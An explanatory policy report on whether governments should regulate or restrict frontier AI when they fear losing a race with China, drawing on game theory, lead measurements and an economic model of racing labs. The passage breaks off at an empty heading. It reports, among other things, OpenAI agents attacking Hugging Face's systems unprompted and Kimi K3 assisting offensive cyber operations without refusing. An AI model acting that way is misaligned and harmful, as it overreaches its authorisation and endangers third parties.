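# How governments decide whether to regulate or restrict AI when they fear losing a race

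## What governments choose between, and why a rival matters

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump postponed signing an executive order under which AI companies would have shared powerful new models with the US government before releasing them. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

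Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) described the draft order as a voluntary framework, and the version Trump signed on June 2 is voluntary too. Even a voluntary order looked like a possible handicap, which suggests how much the fear of a rival weighs in AI policy. Governments want to limit the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They worry about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. They also worry that another state will pull ahead while they are being careful.

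In a small incident in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. No one was hurt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet.

### Regulating and restricting

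Governments regulate an activity when they allow it under conditions, such as requiring drivers to pass a test. They restrict it when they forbid, pause or cap it, or deny access to something it needs, as when they close a street to cars.

Disclosure is the lightest kind of regulation. It requires a developer to publish, or give to the authorities, an account of what its model can do and what dangers it has looked for. Audits go further, because outsiders check whether that account is true. Amodei wants auditors who stay on, with access much like an employee's, and he points to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Testing before release is the heaviest of the three, because a finished product earns nothing while it waits. Trump's June executive order provides for up to 30 days of early government access, but only if the company agrees, CBS News reported in *Trump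 signs AI executive order to give government early look*. American policy has relied on voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. The leaders of six large US technology companies signed another in the fall of 2026, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Restrictions also vary in how much they burden the country that imposes them. A ban on exporting advanced chips costs the chip makers some sales, but it leaves domestic AI developers alone and mainly burdens other countries. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centers lend computing capacity to Chinese customers, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips.

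A cap on the pace of development restricts the government's own companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a detailed version. Frontier companies would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. If the share for outside customers rose to 100%, the cap would become a full halt, because nothing would remain for training. A moratorium is a halt that lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. Amodei's milder cap, quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

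Most real proposals mix regulation and restriction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Three regulate (risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators) and two restrict (the speed limit and a wider pacing of the frontier). The Trump administration objects to rules on American developers but maintains chip controls against Chinese ones.

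Regulation is hardest to distinguish from restriction when governments test models before release. An agency that may only examine a model is regulating, but if it may also block the release, each refusal is a restriction. That is presumably why the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A government can also restrict AI without regulating it first. In June 2026 the administration banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the administration used export control law because there was no AI safety statute.

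How much a measure slows AI is separate from its legal form. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, from delays before public release. The limits slow the growth of capabilities, but the delays do not, because the company keeps building privately. Judging how far a rule would set a country back in a race therefore requires knowing which kind of measure it is.

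### Who decides, and who the rivals are

In the United States, Congress, the president, federal agencies and the states share the power to regulate or restrict AI. Congress can pass statutes that bind every company, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by the fall of 2026. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker that September to delay a recess until lawmakers had agreed on safeguards. A president can act faster through executive orders, but the next president can revoke them just as fast. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, within days of taking office. Federal agencies do much of the detailed work. The Commerce Department writes the chip export rules, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including Chinese ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight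 months behind the leading American models. States also pass their own AI laws, and the dispute over federal preemption is about whether national law should displace them.

Fewer institutions control AI policy in Europe and China. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission, its executive arm, enforces the parts that cover general-purpose models. In China, ministries and regulators write the rules directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI jointly with several ministries in 2023.

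Of the three, the United States has the most advanced AI. On the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than fourteen. That gap is small enough to cause alarm. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, and Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Government testers soon found that Kimi K3 trailed in a more dangerous skill, cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. The European Union mainly writes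 rules for models that other people build. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scores 135 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3, a month older, scores 147. Europe also lacks the computing power to catch up soon. Italy has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips, and France's planned gigawatt-scale sites will at best match what the industry leaders built years earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

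### Race dynamics

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to move faster or drop precautions because others might get ahead. Companies and states both face this pressure. A government can relieve it among companies in its own country with a common rule that binds them all. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so a common rule for them would require an agreement.

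The strength of the pressure depends on the size of the lead and what the winner gets, and people disagree about both. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes that line as the core of the case against slowing down. But a bigger lead may not ease the pressure. The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, the answer was "the larger, the better."

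The winner's advantage is how much more the state that finishes first gains than the one that finishes second. Trump treated it as close to total when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Anthropic has made the more modest claim that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that those countries should be democracies.

Game theory studies such situations, in which people's choices depend on what others choose. A best response is the choice that serves you best given what everyone else is doing, such as joining the shortest checkout line at a supermarket. In a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, everybody is already making a best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone. Checkout lines of equal length are stable because no shopper gains by switching.

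A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. For example, suppose two shops on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. Opening costs an extra day's wages, and if both open, they mostly split the customers they would have had anyway. The figures below are one shop's weekly profit, in invented units, for two versions of this example.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
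|---|---|---|
| Both close on Sunday | 10 | 10 |
| Only this shop opens | 13 | 9 |
| Only the other shop opens | 5 | 5 |
| Both open | 8 | 8 |

In the first column, a shop earns more by opening whatever the other does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if its rival closes, and 8 instead of 5 if its rival opens. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both shops open and earn 8 each, though they would earn 10 each if both closed. In the second column, a shop that opens alone earns only 9, perhaps because few people come to the street for a single shop. Each shop now does better to close if its rival closes and to open if its rival opens. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, both closed and both open, and the shops end up in whichever one each expects the other to choose.

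The two columns differ only in the profit from opening alone, which corresponds to the winner's advantage in the race. That profit also determines what an agreement needs. In the coordination game, a credible promise is enough, because a shop that believes its rival will close wants to close as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise does little, because opening is worth 3 units to a shop that believes its rival will close, and the shops therefore need an inspector and a fine.

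Much of the argument over AI and China is implicitly about this number. Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt, holds that China would want a treaty too if it guaranteed that other nations would stop and came with enough enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the passage. The shop example supports this in either column, since both shops prefer two closed Sundays to two open ones. Enforcement is the hard part, and researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out when rivals could do without it.

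### Unclear rules and two kinds of risk

Companies planning around these choices face two problems that are often called by the same name. Regulatory ambiguity means that an existing rule can be read or applied in more than one way. Regulatory uncertainty is the broader problem of not knowing what the rules are, what they will be, or how they will be enforced.

The June order contains an example of each. Its early-access program is for "frontier" models, which the government is to identify through a classified benchmarking process. The text is ambiguous because a mid-sized developer cannot tell from it whether its next model will count. The order is clear that taking part is voluntary, but nobody knows how long that will last. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want an AI bill that the White House may well resist, as Stanton (2026) reported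 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A court or an official guideline can clear up an ambiguity, but neither can settle what the next Congress will pass.

"Risk" also has two meanings here. Commercial risk is the chance that an investor loses money, and safety risk is the chance that a system harms people. Reducing one can increase the other. A developer that skips a month of testing is less likely to lose customers to a faster competitor but more likely to release something dangerous. The two-week ban on Anthropic's models had the opposite effect. The company lost business, but everyone else became a little safer if the worry about the safeguards was sound. Liability law links the two risks by making the developer pay for the harm. Sacks pointed to this link in September 2026, when he told AI companies to stop pretending that their calls for a slowdown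 were purely altruistic, given the "massive product-liability exposure" they would face after a damaging cyberattack.

### Three positions

Those who want few rules, including Trump and Sacks, argue that slowing American developers would give China the advantage and that companies can take precautions voluntarily. Those who want binding rules on the largest developers, with Amodei now the most prominent, would let development continue but legally require risk assessments, audits and limits on pace at every frontier company. Those who want restriction would either halt the most advanced work, in most versions through a treaty that stops all countries at once, or deny rivals the chips they need for it.

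## The case for few rules while a race is on

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety. In Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is less than two pages long. In it, Trump did not name any rule that had slowed a company down or estimate how much delay any rule had caused. Other people have made most of the argument for the policy.

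### The argument as its supporters make it

Vice President JD Vance gave an early version of this argument at an AI summit in Paris that February. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off. He also warned that some authoritarian governments had used stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, so it mattered who was ahead. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes him telling Europe that it was a terrible mistake for governments to be "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies," and a mistake for their own countries too.

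Free-market think tanks also point to the 1990s, when Congress let personal computing and the internet grow with few rules and American companies came to lead the world in both. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, urged a House committee to let AI be "born free" in the same way. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, his institute welcomed Vance's speech as a vision of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and governments deal with specific harms when they appear. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees, but says cybersecurity and the government's own use of AI may need special treatment.

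The comparison with the internet is a good argument for light rules on a technology whose failures are small and easy to repair. It works less well for a technology that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a government cannot sensibly wait for that harm before responding.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for Cato, Londono (2026) argues that Trump's likely veto of anything heavy-handed gives lawmakers a reason to write a light law that still addresses the core concerns. Londono also argued in the Washington Examiner that every new generation of models will bring additional risks, so an administration that tightens its rules now will probably tighten them again at each release, until the rules smother the technology. Someone who thinks the dangers grow with each generation could accept this forecast and welcome the repeated tightening.

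The companies made their case in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the main submissions. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030," objected to a patchwork of state laws, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and asked for federal preemption. Anthropic wanted the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, particularly around energy, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model for security risks. Each company stood to gain from what it asked for, so the submissions are better evidence of the companies' interests than of the country's.

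Some Democrats also accept the reasoning about China. In a 2026 op-ed, Rep. Liccardo's office argued that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

### Existing law and self-interest

Supporters of few rules usually want some rules, but they hold that the law already covers most of what people fear. Hacking a company is a crime whether or not the hacker uses AI, and NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, concludes that the police and regulators need more resources, not new statutes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, tells Congress in *Free to Prosper* (2025) to rely on existing regulatory frameworks and to reject both a federal department for AI and an international agency like the one for atomic energy. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026)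 approvingly quotes the legal scholar Kristian Stout, who wants policy to focus on harms "rather than speculative risks."

Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a developer whose model causes a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits. Sacks made a similar point when he told the AI companies that their calls for a slowdown had to do with their product liability. On this view, voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord put in writing what a sensible company would do anyway.

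This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms. If a company's chatbot gives customers false information about their loans, the customers can sue, and the company will probably fix it. But lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company that would go bankrupt after a $100 billion disaster has no more to lose from a $1 trillion one, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger one. Criminal law has a different gap, because it usually requires that somebody meant to do wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

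The existing law also gave the Trump administration poor tools when it did become worried, as its ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. A government with a testing law could have ordered Anthropic to fix the models' safeguards by a deadline. Having few regulations can therefore lead to more restriction on short notice.

### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up AI regulation for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice." He writes that its supporters believe each extra month of speed helps national security more than any danger that oversight could prevent would harm it. He does not dispute that national security should be the goal, but he asks whether giving up regulation serves it and finds that the answer depends on three premises.

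- **A lead lasts.** A burst of speed now can become a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- **Rules slow developers noticeably.** Licensing, testing and disclosure cost enough time or money to matter in the race.
- **Speed brings security.** The country that gets there first gains more safety than it loses by deploying AI quickly with few safeguards.

Abiri argues that all of these assumptions must hold and that none does. He is a little too strict in requiring a lasting lead, as he partly concedes. A short lead would be enough if it brought a large advantage, for example if one year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defense before rivals caught up.

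### How long the American lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence about the lead comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

Those figures are nearly two years old, and measurements from 2026 disagree. In March, Stanford put the US lead at 2.7% in its next index and called the gap "effectively closed," according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% after DeepSeek's September release, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But in late November, Tom's Hardware reported a wide gap on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Government testers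 measure the gap in months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller one than CAISI's eight months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

| When | Test | American lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.3% | Abiri |
| February 2025 | Chatbot Arena votes | 1.7% | Abiri |
| March 2026 | Stanford's 2026 index | 2.7% | Business Today |
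| April 2026 | CAISI's own tests | about 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | UK tests of Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| September 2026 | LiveBench | 3% | The Business Times |
| Late November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 65 points to 47 | Tom's Hardware |

The percentages are hard to interpret. On LiveBench, a general test of reasoning, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. DeepSeek came only sixth, so at least five models fit within those 2.3 points, and the test does little to distinguish the best models. The Artificial Analysis index separates them better, but the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do badly, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Part of the wider gap on that index therefore comes from the new tests.

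Measuring the gap in months is more useful, because it shows how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The UK institute thought it had shrunk from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025, while CAISI thought it was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that Artificial Analysis's figures at the time showed it holding steady.

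A small lead can last a long time, though Abiri treats it as temporary. Individual models do lose first place quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. But every model that took over first place was American, so the United States kept its lead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

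The American lead has lasted, but that does not show that it depends on having few rules. American models held first place on Epoch AI's index both while Biden's order was in force and after Trump revoked it. Money and chips are likelier explanations. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed private investment in China, though Stanford's researchers caution that the comparison leaves out much of China's state funding. The United States also has about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China. A duty to publish safety reports would probably not erase advantages of that size.

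A country that leads in AI research can still lose customers to its rivals. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

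Their report undercuts the hope that staying ahead in capability will by itself keep the world on American technology. But supporters of few rules can fairly argue that any cost a rule adds to American models makes Chinese ones look even cheaper. Price was already pushing customers toward Chinese models without a comprehensive federal AI law. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tasks.

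### Whether AI research will widen the lead

The best reply to Abiri is that a small lead may grow once AI does much of the research that produces better AI. In an invented example, two countries each make one point of progress a month, and the leader is seven points ahead. When a country's models reach 100 points, they are good enough at research to double that country's pace, and at 114 points they double it again.

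| | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 7 |
| Month 7 | 114 | 100 | 14 | 7 |
| Month 14 | 142 | 114 | 28 | 7 |

The follower is always seven months behind because it goes through the same stages at the same speeds. But those seven months amount to four times as much progress at the end as at the start. A delay's effect grows for the same reason. If the leader pauses for three months at the beginning, it gives up three points at the old pace, but by month 14 it has 130 points instead of 142 and has lost over 40% of its lead. This is the most serious reason to believe that "every month counts," and it would hold even though today's lead is short.

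It is uncertain whether research is speeding up like this. In November 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study for which it had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

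Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two companies may be at different stages. They may also be measuring different things, since writing code is only one part of research.

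Even if METR is right about Anthropic, the lead grows only if the follower does not get the same help. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers also say their models are speeding up their research. With equal help, the Chinese developers in the example would stay seven months behind. They would fall further back if they lacked the chips to run as many experiments as the leader, and they would catch up faster if they could copy the leader's results. The reply to Abiri therefore depends heavily on export controls and the security of American laboratories, and only partly on the absence of rules.

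### What rules would cost a frontier developer

Thierer argues that European-style rules treat entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent, devastated Europe's digital economy, and weigh most on small firms, which struggle with the paperwork. Abiri responds by citing Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who blames Europe's lag mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, and rigid immigration and labor rules. But Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do damage, which gives Thierer some support on small firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

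Frontier developers are large enough that the cost of outside audits will not decide the race. Illinois has enacted the first law that requires an annual outside audit of large AI models, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Few published figures exist for what such an audit costs a frontier developer, but a hundred full-time auditors at $500,000 each, a deliberately high estimate, would cost $50 million a year. OpenAI has estimated that a single five-gigawatt data center could cost $100 billion, two thousand times as much.

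Time might. Abiri collects cases in which regulation did not slow an industry, or even helped it, and they vary in quality.

- **Financial startups.** Britain's financial regulator lets some startups test products under its supervision, and startups in the program raised 15% more funding. But such programs mostly make existing rules easier to live with. They tell us less about the effect of adding new ones.
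- **Data checks at IBM.** IBM reported that common standards for tracking where data came from cut its processing time by more than half. IBM adopted those standards itself, so this is evidence about good housekeeping more than about law.
- **Investors.** In a survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make a market grow. The market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and not AI.
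- **Medicines.** After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992 and later years, the US regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.

The medicines case shows that a regulator with enough staff and fixed deadlines can work much faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. Chinese regulators approved eleven companies' AI services within a month of new rules taking effect in 2023, yet they held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they assessed its security. Abiri mentions the delay to show that Chinese companies face real rules. It does show that, but it also shows that a rule can set a developer back by about as long as the gap between the two countries.

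How much a rule reduces a technical lead depends on the kind of rule. Audits and disclosure can go on while a company keeps developing, so they need not cause much delay. Requiring approval before release does delay a product, and a slow agency could delay it by months, but the developer mainly loses revenue and the chance to learn from how customers use the product. Of these rules, only a limit on development itself directly uses up the technical lead. Amodei, who wants such a limit, accepts that the slowdown should be no longer than the lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that slowing down by more than the lead would let Chinese projects that have not slowed down pull ahead.

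### Whether speed brings security

The last premise rests on an old idea that overwhelming strength keeps the peace. A.F.K. Organski, a political scientist whom Abiri cites, argued that the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Some analysts think AI could give a country compounding advantages in spying, cyber operations and military planning that a rival could never overcome. At the extreme, the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate all the others.

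Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing for this prize has three dangers. The United States might lose the race it started. The race might cause a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles, and each side could misjudge its strength or fear that its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. And whoever wins might lose control of the AI. The last danger bears most directly on the case for few rules, because a country that hurries has less time to find out whether it can control what it is building. The value of the prize is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

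Much of what the leader gains also reaches its rivals. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, The Korea Times reported. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a better one. Several Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it, according to Tom's Hardware. To the extent that it does, American advances also speed up Chinese progress, and an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

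Capabilities then spread beyond governments. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Safeguards do not necessarily spread with the capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing when British and American government testers asked it to. Kimi K3 was far worse at this than the best American models. But if the pattern continues, criminals will be able to run a model about as capable as today's best American one, with weak safeguards, some months from now.

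Abiri takes this spread as proof that racing is futile, because the racing country ends up giving dangerous tools to its enemies. He thinks only regulation can hold back disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons after that, and eventually AI that nobody controls. But if AI capabilities spread as fast as he believes, American rules cannot stop them either. A law requiring American developers to add safeguards does nothing to a Chinese model that a criminal has already downloaded. Supporters of few rules can fairly say that such a law would burden only the more careful companies.

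Both sides do better if they treat the lead as a head start for defense. For a few months, American companies and agencies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use their models to find and fix security holes in banks, hospitals and power grids before anyone else has the same tools. This would improve security without requiring a permanent lead. The gain depends on how the leaders use those months, and a company that spends all of them building the next model gets almost none of it.

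### What each premise still needs

The lead would grow only if AI sped up research more in the United States than in China and American laboratories kept their results from leaking. METR's estimate covers one American company. A comparable estimate for a Chinese developer would be more useful than another leaderboard.

Supporters of few rules still need to show how many months a specific rule would delay a frontier developer. Requiring approval before release could cause a long delay, as Baidu found. But they have not shown that audits and disclosure would use up more than a small fraction of the lead, and until they do, the fear of China is a weak argument against those rules.

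The claim about security holds only if the leading companies use part of their head start to work on defense and to check that they can control their own systems, even though no law requires them to do either. The pressure of the race discourages each company from doing so.

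## The case for binding rules on the largest developers

A company that spends three extra months testing a model loses customers and ground to competitors, and it bears those losses alone. If the testing prevents a disaster, everyone benefits, including the competitors that did not delay. Supporters of binding rules think this mismatch explains why executives who warn about AI keep building it as fast as they can, and why promises to slow down will fail.

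In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced their support, as Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. That month they signed the voluntary White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump has encouraged "self-policing," according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

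### A model of three racing companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how strong this pressure might be. The model follows three American companies through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its computing power among three uses: research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The companies choose only the capability share. Safety research stays at 5%, and customers get the rest.

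A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers. In Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A company that slows down therefore reaches each stage better prepared, but it also spends more months at that stage.

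Two further assumptions turn this into a race. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Now suppose one company is deciding whether to take a month longer. Waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected value because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. In return it gets a better chance of surviving. But the other two companies carry on as before, so the improvement is only a third of what it would be if all three waited. The company will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would make survival at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, more likely. (These are relative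 changes. A 1% improvement takes a 50% chance of survival to 50.5%.)

If a common rule makes all three companies wait a month, their odds of winning don't change. Each company loses only the 0.25%, so waiting is worthwhile whenever it improves survival by more than that, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

### What slows the race and what does not

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
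|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back alone | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | about 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, no limit on speed | 75% | about 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two lengths marked "about" follow from putting Gan's research shares into his formula for arrival dates. The other figures are his.

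When one company holds back alone, its rivals slow down a little, presumably because they have one fewer serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. A joint promise would not last either, because once all three companies were going slowly, each could gain by speeding up again. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that shops face over opening on Sundays.

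Adding companies increases the risk. Two companies each use 11% of their computing power for research, but four or five each use as much as they can, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81%.

Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. But if audits pushed every company to spend five times as much on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, as the third row of the table shows. The companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share to 75%.

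The model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. Spending 75% on research and 25% on safety leaves nothing for serving customers, and the companies in the model accept this only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of what they maximize. A real company needs that revenue and would probably speed up less. Even with the exaggeration, better safety work does nearly as much in this model as a common rule that delays everyone by up to a year. Audits could therefore be well worth having even if they do not slow the race.

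Under the common rule that does best, a company spends 0.06% of its computing power on research, which means it has nearly stopped. It still makes progress only because Gan assumes that its computing power doubles every six months, so that by the end 0.06% is more than its entire capacity at the start. In this report's terms, the rule is a restriction, and close to a moratorium. Most supporters of binding rules have in mind limits on pace more like the one in the fourth row.

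Gan also finds that the companies would choose the slow pace on their own if each published its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. He treats this as an ideal case. In practice companies would publish late, keep some research private, and hand their results to foreign rivals.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan says that his inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing companies spend 50% on research, then calculates how much a head start must matter to make them do so. The model therefore shows how strongly a prize would have to motivate companies if his other assumptions were right, but it cannot show that they are racing for one.

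A common rule helps much less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. Below about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because no prize, however strong, would lead companies to choose a 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that his model should use a higher figure because it applies only if a fast takeoff happens. The calculation also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

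Companies would still race under either breakdown. When the danger is small, they go faster than 50% even without a prize. When the takeoff is short and a head start matters as much as before, they spend the maximum on research.

The most important assumption for policy is that safety research makes steady progress while everyone waits. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, waiting would only prolong the danger, and there would be no reason to slow anyone down, even with a common rule. People who think researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by working with it should therefore expect less from a slowdown.

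The model also includes only what the companies would lose. Including the harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for a rule, while including the public benefits of faster progress, such as new medicines, would weaken it.

### Short races and long races

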